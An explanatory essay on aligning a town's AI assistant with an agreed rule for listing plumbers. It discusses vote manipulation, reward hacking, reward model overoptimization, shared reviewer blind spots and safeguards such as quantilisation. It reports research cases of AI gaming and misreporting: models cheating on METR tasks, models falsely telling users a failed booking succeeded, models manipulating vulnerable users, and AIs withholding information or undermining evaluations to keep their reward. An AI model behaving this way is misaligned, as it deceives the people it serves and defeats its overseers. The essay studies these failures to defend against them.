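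The council could also look for accounts that vote alike, as X does. This would catch a careless campaign, but members of a tenants' association may vote alike because they sincerely agree. If the council discards their votes, it silences people for organising, which they are entitled to do. A fairer approach would be to recalculate the result without the suspicious votes and investigate only if the outcome changes.

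Huang and colleagues required people to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which makes flooding slower. A limit of one proposal per person would restrict it further, though a resident with two good ideas would have to choose between them. Merging similar proposals before the vote would stop a campaign from getting ten chances to pass the cut-off. But the consultation's organiser would write the merged version and could weaken it, so the people who submitted the originals should be able to reject the merger.

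The council should also show each participant a random selection of statements. The simulations by Truong and colleagues suggest that this would make suppression harder, because bad raters had the most influence when other people concentrated on one side's notes. Random assignment also prevents campaigners from going straight to the proposal they care about. The drawback is that residents may never get to vote on the issue that matters most to them.

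### When to publish the votes

Publishing the votes and the formula lets outsiders check the organiser's work. X's openness made both studies of Community Notes possible. Openness also helps attackers, who can use the data to learn how to imitate different viewpoints. Selvam and colleagues estimate that preparing the published notes for a model that does this would cost at most \$20. X delays publishing its data by 48 hours, but this doesn't prevent the imitation, because people's viewpoints change little in two days.

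A town that holds a single consultation can avoid most of this problem by publishing the formula beforehand and the anonymised votes after voting closes. Campaigners could still guess how householders vote, but they couldn't fit a model to the current votes. This works less well if the council consults the same residents every year, because campaigners can study the previous year's votes before the next consultation.

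## Training an AI on the agreed terms without inviting exploitation

Suppose residents answered the town's consultation honestly, nobody packed the vote, and the council adopted the compromise on plumbers, which is to list firms by price and label the local ones. Engineers must now train the assistant to follow it. The text leaves many situations open, and any score the engineers use will capture only part of what residents agreed to. A capable system can therefore earn a high score without following the agreement.

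### Gaps in the agreed text

A complete contract would specify what each side must do, and what it gets in return, in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such a contract to a reward function, which scores everything an AI might do. It argues that complete versions of either are practically impossible. People can't foresee every situation, and writing down the ones they do foresee costs time and money. Courts can't enforce terms they can't verify, just as engineers can't train an AI on a quality that no known method captures. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide.

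Human contracts work anyway because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room, with a reward for each box. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the vase doesn't affect its reward. A person paid per box would walk around the vase, even if her contract had no term about vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like this one implied terms. Because both sides can rely on implied terms, they are more willing to sign an incomplete contract.

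Whether a robot carrying boxes should avoid breaking a vase in its path depends on the situation. The boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to those same patients. A penalty for changing anything in the room can't account for this, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want an AI to learn how a community would judge an action in context, and to count predicted condemnation against the action. This differs from learning individual preferences, because a norm is a stable pattern in a group's behavior that can't be worked out from its members' wishes alone.

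The plumber rule needs implied terms too. If a resident's kitchen is flooding at two in the morning, the assistant shouldn't start its list with a cheap firm that opens at nine. But the community's predicted reaction is another proxy. Suppose breaking an implied term raises the assistant's score by 2, residents notice one breach in ten, and each breach they notice lowers the score by 10. The expected penalty is 1, so the assistant still gains by breaking the term. A penalty based on what residents would think if they knew all the facts would be 10 every time. The assistant can't learn this from complaint records alone, because they contain only the breaches that somebody noticed. The council would also have to investigate a random sample of conversations.

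Filling gaps later also gives a sufficiently strategic AI a reason to withhold information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an AI that expects people to rewrite its reward could do this to keep the current one. They suggest treating an AI's willingness to ask for human input as a sign of alignment, since a badly aligned system has more to lose from correction. But they add that such a system could ask often about harmless decisions and never about the ones people would overrule.

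### Do implied terms require human values in full?

Researchers in contractualist alignment think an AI could learn implied terms without learning everything people value. It could infer the terms from how people behave in a role and how they judge others who hold it, while staying uncertain about which terms are missing. For example, these researchers expect nearly every use of AI to have its own limits on acquiring power, which an AI could learn as part of the job. Learning the implied terms would take far less information than modeling every resident's preferences.

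Critics reply that norms do little good if an AI reads them literally without understanding their purpose. They argue that understanding the purpose would take much the same knowledge of people as learning human values directly, so learning norms would not be much easier. They also doubt that rules made for humans would work in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses studied us to find out what the rules were for.

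The contractualists accept that this worry becomes serious if AI systems come to run most of the economy. Until then, they expect AI mainly to help people with work they already do, where existing norms apply or need to be extended only modestly.

The contractualists are probably right about the plumber rule. People have long run directories and enquiry desks, and an assistant would learn most of the implied terms from a record of callers' objections. The critics have a stronger case when an AI can do something no clerk could. A clerk who favours his cousin's firm affects a few callers a day, but an assistant with a slight bias towards one firm could bankrupt all the others. No established custom covers that situation, so the AI would have to understand why favouritism is wrong.

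Another objection is that an AI might follow norms only while people can correct it. The contractualists regard this as a separate problem, because it concerns whether training gives the AI the intended goal at all. It would affect an AI trained on individual preferences just as much.

### Features the agreement leaves out

An agreement can also omit something residents care about in every conversation. The earlier example of a survey that never asked about privacy used the model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. If optimisation settles on a final state in this model, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum, because the AI could otherwise lower it and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the conditions under which any fixed, incomplete objective eventually brings people below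 whatever level of welfare we choose:

- Pushing any attribute far enough in either direction, up or down, makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses.

In their illustration, advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and community well-being matter equally to a platform that recommends content. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, and the objective includes only the first two. Suppose the scores start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. Shifting resources to revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four scores are 5. But the objective keeps rising until revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are 0, which leaves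 a total of 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to forbid the AI to change the omitted attributes. With variety and well-being fixed at 6, revenue and engagement can each rise to 3.74, which brings the total for all four to 19.5. But the AI would have to avoid changing a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always includes the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. In the example, people would switch to variety and well-being as soon as these fell below 5. This guarantees improvement only if the AI doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to turn it off at once. Combining both remedies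 gives the best outcome in the model, a total of 20.

A town could follow this advice by reopening its agreement every few months. But the council would need to know which neglected attribute now matters most, and each group of residents would gain by saying it was the one they cared about. So even if people answer honestly in the first consultation, each revision gives them a new reason to misreport.

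### Optimising a learned reward

In RLHF, the score comes from a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how optimising against such a model goes wrong (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). They used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained smaller reward models on its judgments. They then optimised language models against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

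When a system simply generates $n$ answers and picks the one with the highest predicted reward, they found that the gain in gold score roughly follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain peaks when the system picks from about 148 answers and disappears when it picks from 24 million. The decline was milder with larger reward models and with more training data. Since the gold standard was also a model, the experiment doesn't measure how quickly answers become worse for people.

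The decline is common but doesn't always happen. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for it in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with many pairs of true and proxy rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

Much more capable systems still exploit the way people score them. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, reported in June 2026 that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored cheating. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on another 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 50% if the evaluators discard those attempts. A council that checks only whether the assistant finished a job would record 60%, and training on that record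 would reward the cheating.

### Knowing when to stop

If the true value rises before it falls, engineers could in principle stop training at the peak. Karwowski and colleagues explain what the engineers would need to know. Suppose residents value each unit of accuracy at 1 and each unit of charm at 0.2, but the reward model gives both a weight of 1. Training improves both equally until twice the accuracy plus the charm reaches 12, which is the limit. The assistant then has 4 units of each, worth 4.8 to residents. It can still raise its reward by giving up one unit of accuracy for two of charm. If training continues to the end, the assistant has no accuracy and 12 units of charm. The reward has risen from 8 to 12, while the value to residents has halved to 2.4.

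The stopping rule depends on the angle between the true weights and the proxy's weights when both are drawn as arrows, which is about 34 degrees in this example. Engineers should stop when the reward gained per unit of movement falls below a threshold, the sine of this angle times the length of the proxy's arrow. The threshold here is 0.78, and the gain per unit is 1.41 on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so they correctly stop after the first. If they wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.25 and they would continue to the end.

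When the angle was correct, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments. But it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle could fall.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI. Training never produces exactly the behaviour that scores best, because data, computing power and models are all finite, and the score is itself only a proxy for what the developers want. Whether further optimisation then helps or harms depends on how the tail of the errors compares with the tail of the goal itself, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang found. The paper argues that nobody can calculate this because nobody can write the goal down as a formula, and concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

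The argument relies on theorems that cover particular families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. It also too quickly assumes that people can't measure what they can't write down. Residents can judge whether a conversation went well without a formula for it, and Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgments to estimate the angle.

But measurement fails when errors are rare and enormous. Suppose each conversation is worth 1 unit to the town, but one in 10,000 does 20,000 units of damage. The average value is then about −1 per conversation. A test of 1,000 conversations would contain no disaster 90% of the time, and the assistant would look beneficial. Engineers may therefore be able to find a stopping point when errors are frequent and limited in size, but Maier and colleagues are right to worry about rare, enormous errors.

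### How much information a safe objective needs

The council could try to describe residents' values in enough detail to leave no dangerous gap. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information that would take for a very capable AI with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the AI brings them about. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold. The threshold lies between what people would get from an AI that acts at random, which is useless but mostly harmless, and the much worse result of an AI pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill.

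The number of bits the objective must contain about people's true values is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right],$$

where $v$ is the safety threshold and $q$ is a small number that reflects how well an AI with an arbitrary goal would do. The number $p$ is the highest chance, across all outcomes, that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried. It matters because describing one safe outcome isn't enough if the AI can't reach it. The objective must in effect contain a long list of alternatives.

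With a threshold of 0.5 and a $q$ of 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits. An answer to a question with two options provides at most one bit, so each of the town's 20,000 adults would have to answer at least 200 questions, which is a long survey but a possible one. If $p$ is one in a billion, each would have to answer at least 200,000, which is impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be impossible to meet in practice, because they think a single outcome might take terabytes to specify.

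The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. An extension allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes but none between clusters. People's values are more regular than either version assumes. Someone who objects to a blackout in one town will object to one in the next, and residents who agree on a reason reveal far more about their values than residents who label one case. The theorem is better evidence against relying on many separate judgments than against agreements in general.

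It also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly. "List firms by price and label the local ones" is a rule about what the assistant does, and the assistant can't satisfy it by changing the town. "Maximise residents' satisfaction with their plumbers" scores an outcome, and the assistant could pursue it by discouraging complaints. A council that has the choice should prefer the first for training. The drawback is that the assistant won't discover a better way to serve residents than the written rule.

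### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

When engineers discover that an AI exploits a gap in its score, which researchers call reward hacking, they usually patch the gap. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this can't eliminate the problem. They imagine an AI that divides limited effort among several qualities, only some of which the evaluation covers. If $w$ is a quality's true weight, $r$ is its weight in the score and $\lambda$ is how strongly the score drives the AI's behaviour, the AI acts as if the quality had weight

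$$\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w.$$

For a quality outside the evaluation, $r$ is 0. Such a quality never gets more effort than it should and usually gets less.

Suppose accuracy, friendliness and privacy each have a true weight of 1, but the score weights them at 1, 2 and 0. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the assistant has 3 units of effort. It would serve residents best by spending one unit on each, for a total value of 3. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, it spends 0.86 on accuracy, 1.93 on friendliness and 0.21 on privacy, for a total value of 2.78. This is an equilibrium because no other division of effort would give a higher total under the assistant's own weights.

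Even an inevitable distortion can be small. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total is 2.99. So, at least in this example, gaps in the evaluation do little harm if engineers get the assistant to care about the residents' goal.

Wang and Huang also propose an index to predict which qualities will get too much effort. It is a quality's weight in the AI's behaviour divided by its true weight. They claim that any quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort, but this is wrong even in their own model. If the score's weight on accuracy rises to 1.05, the index for accuracy is just above 1, but accuracy still gets only 0.89 units because so much effort goes to friendliness. The index is more useful as a rough guide to which qualities to check first.

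They are also too pessimistic about overall ratings. They argue that a single score covers only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But if the score were the sum of all three qualities, the assistant could give residents the full 3 by maximising it. Each quality has to affect the score by the right amount, so a council that uses an overall rating needs to check that a breach of privacy would lower it.

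Their argument about tools is more persuasive. An assistant that can search, book, pay and send messages may use each tool correctly and still combine them badly, for instance by paying before the resident has confirmed the booking. If half of all pairs of tools interact, a council has 7 things to check with 4 tools (the tools themselves and 3 interactions) and 115 with 20 tools. A council that can run one and a half checks per tool would cover 86% of them with 4 tools but only 26% with 20. This counts every interaction equally, so a council could do much better by checking the dangerous ones first.

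Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable AI would start to undermine the evaluation, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They give a partial argument for this but do not claim to prove it.

### Many reviewers with the same blind spot

An agreement might be a safer proxy than one person's judgment because it draws on the judgment of many. More people will notice more omissions. A survey of all residents can include privacy even if only one of them thinks of it. But combining their judgments reduces mistakes only if they don't all make the same ones.

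Suppose five reviewers check the assistant's proposals, and any one of them can block a proposal. Each misses a harmful proposal 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it only once in 100,000 cases. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5% of harmful proposals, perhaps because they all rely on the same summary, about 50 out of every 1,000 will pass. Each reviewer can still have an error rate of 10%, so testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal that their errors are shared. Adding 45 more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't catch those 50 proposals.

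The blind spot matters more when an AI searches for options that reviewers will approve. Suppose one draft in a hundred is harmful, and harmful drafts that pass review score higher than the rest. The table shows the chance that at least one harmful draft passes, in which case the search selects one.

| Drafts searched | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 40% |
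| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99% |

The AI can exploit the blind spot without knowing what it is, by generating enough drafts and keeping the best one that passes.

Simulated parties are especially likely to share blind spots, because a council would probably run them all on the same language model. Five people with different jobs, who read the original proposal separately, would be a better check than fifty simulated residents. If a proposal passed whenever three of the five approved it, about 9 in 1,000 harmful proposals would get through even if the reviewers' errors were independent. Letting any reviewer block a proposal is much safer, but then each of them can hold out, which is what makes unanimous agreements hard to reach.

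### Changing what the parties want

So far the assistant has had to satisfy residents, or the people who review its work. It could instead change the residents so that they are easier to satisfy.

The Nash product shows how the assistant could gain from this. With the town's original values, the compromise has the highest product, 12. Suppose the assistant persuades householders that buying locally is a civic duty, so that they value "local firms first" at 9 instead of 5. The product for that rule rises from 7 to 35. The assistant could also leave residents' opinions of the rules alone and make the fallback, the telephone helpline, look worse. If householders came to value the helpline at 1 instead of 4, "local firms first" would score 28 and the compromise 24. Householders would then get the rule that is worst for them because they had lost confidence in their fallback. The council can prevent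 this second trick by fixing the value of the fallback before the assistant starts work.

Standard training methods assume that people's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) shows that when preferences change over time, partly in response to what the AI does, these methods can reward the AI for influencing people in ways they may not want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for such change. Each either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious.

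The plumber example shows why the choice is hard. The campaign for local firms is a success, with a product of 35, if the council judges the assistant by residents' final values, but a failure, with a product of 7, if it uses their original values. Yet a householder might change her mind because she has learned that the last local plumber is about to close, and the council would be wrong to ignore that by sticking to her original values. The council could try to use the values residents would have had without the assistant, but nobody can observe those, and they become harder to estimate the longer everyone uses it.

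An AI can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) describes language models trained to get positive feedback from simulated users in situations such as therapy and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users, for example by telling them that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Extra safety training and filtering by another AI helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

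The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. It does show that average satisfaction is a poor safeguard. In a town of 20,000 adults, 2% is 400 people. An auditor who read one conversation from each of 100 randomly chosen residents would have a 13% chance of missing all of them. An auditor who posed as an ordinary resident might never see the behaviour at all.

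Current systems are also persuasive enough for this to matter. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results are evidence of persuasive ability but not of manipulation, because good arguments also persuade people. But an assistant with this ability, trained to maximise residents' endorsement, would have an effective way to get it.

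### Agreement without manipulation

Contractualists exclude agreements that one side gets by deception or manipulation, as Levine and colleagues do in their definition of a contract. Without this exclusion, an AI that could make people accept anything could justify whatever it wanted.

Gauthier and Scanlon would object for different reasons. In Gauthier's bargain, a party with false beliefs may give up something it wants to keep. Scanlon would object even if the rule turned out to benefit the person, because an assistant that frightens a householder into supporting local firms hasn't justified the rule to her.

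The condition is hard to measure. Checking the assistant's statements for falsehoods would catch the lie about the booking, but an assistant can also mislead with true statements. It could tell every householder about the one cheap plumber who flooded a kitchen and never mention the hundreds who did good work. Asking residents whether they feel manipulated doesn't help much either, because people usually don't notice when manipulation succeeds.

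The council could randomly assign some residents to discuss the plumber rule with the assistant and give the others a neutral leaflet. Suppose 70% of the first group and 50% of the second then support "local firms first". The difference shows that the assistant influenced people, but they might have learned something. The council could next tell the first group how the assistant chose its arguments and what it left out. If their support fell to 55%, most of the effect would seem to have depended on residents not knowing this.

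Even this result would be ambiguous. Some residents might withdraw their support out of annoyance, even though the arguments were sound. Others might stand by a view they were manipulated into, because people tend to defend positions they have already taken. The wording of the disclosure would also affect how residents respond, so the assistant shouldn't write it.

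## Testing a procedure and choosing among the defences

The leaflet experiment tests one assistant for one fault. A reviewer judging the town's whole procedure can run five tests. The first needs only a computer, so the council should run it before anyone votes. The last is possible only after the assistant has dealt with real residents.

### Searching for profitable lies

The reviewer starts by computing each participant's regret, the most they could gain from a false report. An and Du give the formula:

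$$\text{Regret}_i = \max_{\hat v_i}\; u_i(\hat v_i, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i}).$$

$v_i$ stands for participant $i$'s true values, $\hat v_i$ for a false report, $v_{-i}$ for everyone else's reports, and $u_i$ for the participant's actual utility from the outcome. Under a strategyproof rule, every participant has zero regret.

The Nash bargain over plumbers does badly on this test. Shopkeepers have a regret of 3, because their best lie replaces the compromise (worth 6 to them) with local firms first (worth 9). Householders have a regret of 2. Each regret is half the difference in value between that group's best and worst rules.

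A reviewer who only tries fallbacks within 2 points of the true ones would wrongly conclude that neither group can gain by lying, because shopkeepers have to claim a fallback above 4.5 to gain and householders one above 6.3. An and Du recommend longer searches from many starting points. Designers can also build a payment rule in a form that makes lying unprofitable, but this works only if people value outcomes in the way the design assumes. Researchers have tried to prove that a trained auction network is strategyproof, but so far only in restricted settings, because a proof has to cover every possible set of values.

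The formula covers only one liar at a time, so the reviewer should repeat the search with coalitions and duplicate accounts. The test can't show whether anybody will lie. It also assumes that the liar knows what everyone else reported, which overstates the danger when reports are secret.

### Asking people who took no part

Next, the reviewer asks new people whether they endorse the winning draft and compares the result with the prediction. The figures here and in the next test are invented. Suppose the council has searched a thousand drafts of the plumber rule, and its model predicts that 81% of residents will endorse the winning draft. The reviewer shows it to 200 randomly chosen residents who had no part in the survey or the drafting, and 122 of them (61%) endorse it.

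The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{200}} \approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 54% to 68%. The prediction is far outside it, so the search has probably picked a draft that the model overrates.

A sample of 200 can miss smaller errors. If the model predicts 65% support and true support is 60%, the test will detect the difference only about 30% of the time. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points either way takes about 2,300 people. Results for separate groups are even less precise. With 20 shopkeepers in the sample, the margin for shopkeepers alone is about 22 points either way.

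The council can't use the same test to choose between drafts, because Goodhart's curse applies here too. If ten drafts each have 60% support and the council shows each one to 200 people, the highest-scoring draft will score about 65% on average, so the council will need another sample to check it.

Even if the 61% figure is accurate, the people who endorsed the text may have understood it differently, so the reviewer should also ask them what the assistant should do when somebody wants a plumber.

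### Raising the optimisation in steps

The reviewer can now repeat the search at several strengths and show each winning draft to a different 200 people.

| Drafts searched | Predicted endorsement | Fresh endorsement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 57% | 1 point |
| 10 | 67% | 64% | 3 points |
| 100 | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| 1,000 | 81% | 61% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 88% | 49% | 39 points |

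It is a bad sign if predicted endorsement keeps rising while fresh endorsement falls. Between 100 and 10,000 drafts, fresh endorsement falls by 17 points, about 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. The smaller fall from 66% to 61% could be chance, and the reviewer would need about 1,450 people at each step to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. But the gap between predicted and fresh endorsement is already clear at 1,000 drafts, so the council should stop at 100 or fewer. It should also run several searches at each strength, because a single winning draft may be unusually good or bad.

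It matters that people check the winners of the search rather than a sample of ordinary drafts. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use a limited number of human labels to correct a judge, a model that scores outputs in place of people. Suppose the judge overrates 100 particular drafts that together make up 1% of what a drafting model ordinarily writes. A reviewer who checks ordinary drafts will find the judge right 99% of the time. If training then multiplies the odds of an overrated draft by 1,000, overrated drafts rise from 1% of the output to 91%.

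In Dandapanthula and colleagues' simplified model, each label corrects the judge only on the draft that a person has labelled. With these numbers, their theorem implies that 7,000 labels on ordinary drafts would, with 95% confidence, still leave more than half of the trained model's output bad. About 1,540 labels would be enough if the reviewer sampled from the "envelope", a distribution that favours whatever training might produce if the judge were somewhat wrong. One way to do this is to train a model against the uncorrected judge and keep its rarer outputs more often. The comparison understates how well ordinary sampling would work, because a real reviewer could generalise from one bad draft to similar ones. But in experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, they found that envelope samples reduced reward hacking where ordinary samples didn't. Their theory assumes that the judge is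 fairly close to the truth, which they admit designers usually can't verify.

If the reviewer finds several faults, those that recur across topics deserve attention first. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the answers that passed were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all the problems shared one. The 16% is a rough average of ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%. Two corrections that removed the same number of errors from the checker led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. For the town, a flattering phrase that the predictor overrates in every rule is probably a more urgent problem than one it overrates only in the rule on plumbers.

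Stepwise testing doesn't show what happens under stronger optimisation than the reviewer tried. The reviewer also finds the breaking point only by going past it, so the argument by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate it in advance still applies. Going past that point is harmless when the reviewer is testing drafts on paper, but it can do harm when an assistant is already making payments for residents.

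### Changing the list, the wording and the sample

A sound result should survive changes that have nothing to do with what residents want. The reviewer can make four of them.

- Drop a losing option or add a reworded copy of one. The Nash product still selects the compromise if price order only leaves the list. A rule that works like the Borda count may change its winner, as the extra price-order answers showed.
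- List the parties differently. The plumber rule fails here, because local firms first wins by 49 to 48 once the tradespeople form their own association.
- Describe the same rule in different words to two randomly chosen halves of the sample. With 100 people in each half, only a difference of about 14 points or more stands out from chance. Detecting smaller effects takes many more people, about 770 per version for a margin of 5 points.
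- Redraw the sample by computer from the answers already collected. If 108 of 200 people prefer the compromise to local firms first, local firms first will win in about 11% of the redrawn samples.

If the outcome changes, the organiser has had more influence than the residents may realise. The test doesn't show which version is right, so the council still has to justify counting the tradespeople with the shopkeepers. It also can't detect an option missing from every version, so the reviewer should ask someone outside the council to write a few of the versions.

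### Returning to the parties with real cases

The last test is to ask residents about things the assistant has done. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a stated principle rarely determines its own application, so somebody has to interpret it. He cites research by Buyl and colleagues, who found that in a large share of the comparisons developers use in training, the developers' principles either conflicted or didn't favour either answer. Choosing which of two plumbers with the same price to list first is a case of this kind. If the assistant puts the local one first in 90% of ties, it is following a policy that nobody agreed to.

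Razeghi adds that an audit of fixed examples can miss such policies, because the assistant writes its own answers once it is in use. If 10% of its answers are of kinds absent from the audit, the true breach rate could be as high as 11% even when the audit finds a rate of 1%. The reviewer should therefore draw real conversations at random, remove names, and ask both shopkeepers and householders whether each answer is what they agreed to. The result is bad if many people who endorsed the rule reject the answers, or if one group rejects them far more often than the other.

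Finding no breach in 200 conversations is still consistent with a breach rate of up to 1.5%, or 300 breaches in 20,000 conversations. People may also miss a harm that the record doesn't show, such as a cheaper firm that the assistant never listed. By this time, the assistant may also have changed what residents want. If a panel judged some imagined cases before launch and residents judged the same cases a year later, comparing their judgments would reveal a shift in opinion, but not whether the assistant caused it.

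### Choosing from the best fraction

Engineers can also limit the damage from faults that these tests miss. One way, called quantilisation, is not to take the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces it. Her motivating example is an AI that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it causes a crash.

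A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as the drafts an honest clerk might write. It ranks the drafts by the proxy, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random. No draft is then more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was to come from the clerk. If the clerk's drafts cause an average hidden harm of $k$, the quantiliser's average harm is therefore at most $k/q$, however badly the proxy ranks them.

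Suppose one in 1,000 of the clerk's drafts contains an unnoticed clause that leaves the town 100 points worse off, so $k$ is 0.1. The predicted values below are invented.

| Fraction kept | Average predicted value | Hidden harm, at most | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Best 10% | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Best 1% | 8 | 10 | −2 |

Keeping the top 10% gives the best guarantee. If the harmful drafts score highest, a system that picks the top draft out of 10,000 will almost certainly choose a harmful one, and the town will lose 100 points.

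The guarantee requires that drafts are never better than they score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to drafts that can be better than they score by up to $c$ points, which lowers the guarantee by a further $c(1-q)/q$. With $c = 2$, the guarantee for the best 10% falls from 6 to −12. It falls because the quantiliser discards low-scoring drafts, and the clerk's average may have looked acceptable only because hidden benefits in those drafts offset harmful ones. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only copying the clerk has any guarantee.

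Carey also tested quantilisers on a car-driving task, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, they beat agents that maximised the proxy. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation of human players in the driving task and the pinball game, and only the most selective quantiliser clearly beat imitation with the robot.

Whoever supplies the trusted distribution can also skew it. If a campaign provides a tenth of the town's drafts through open submissions, and these score best, a quantiliser that keeps the best 10% will pick one every time. The bound also grows with repeated use. An assistant that quantilises five decisions in a row at 10% can make a given chain of actions 100,000 times as likely as it would be if the clerk chose.

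### Stopping early and staying near a reference model

The stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues fails if engineers set too tight a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the bound is too loose, they only stop sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues also suggest pausing at the stopping point to learn more about the true reward before continuing. In the town, engineers could stop at 100 drafts, ask new residents, correct the predictor and start again.

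Engineers can instead penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this training. They maximise

$$E_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $U$ is the proxy reward, $\pi$ the trained model, $\pi_0$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one.

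Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how well the penalty works depends on the tail of the proxy's errors. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are extremely rare, and unrelated to true value, optimising under a weak enough penalty can make true value as high as we like. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some models can get an enormous proxy reward while staying very close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

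Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. If training makes this answer appear once in a thousand times, the average reward rises by about 10, but the model's divergence from the reference model is only 0.006. Raising the chance of a good answer from 30% to 60% produces a divergence of 0.19, more than thirty times as much. A penalty on divergence therefore discourages the real improvement more than the exploit.

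Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. But they suspect that real errors aren't independent of true value, and they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit prevents this failure. Predicted endorsement has such a limit, since it can't exceed 100%, but the limit doesn't cap the harm from a text that residents endorse.

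The penalty also preserves faults that the reference model already has. Li and colleagues explain that, at the exact optimum, it leaves the relative odds of equally scored answers unchanged. If 13% of the answers that pass a check on a given question are wrong before training, 13% of passing answers will still be wrong afterwards, however strong the penalty is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy.

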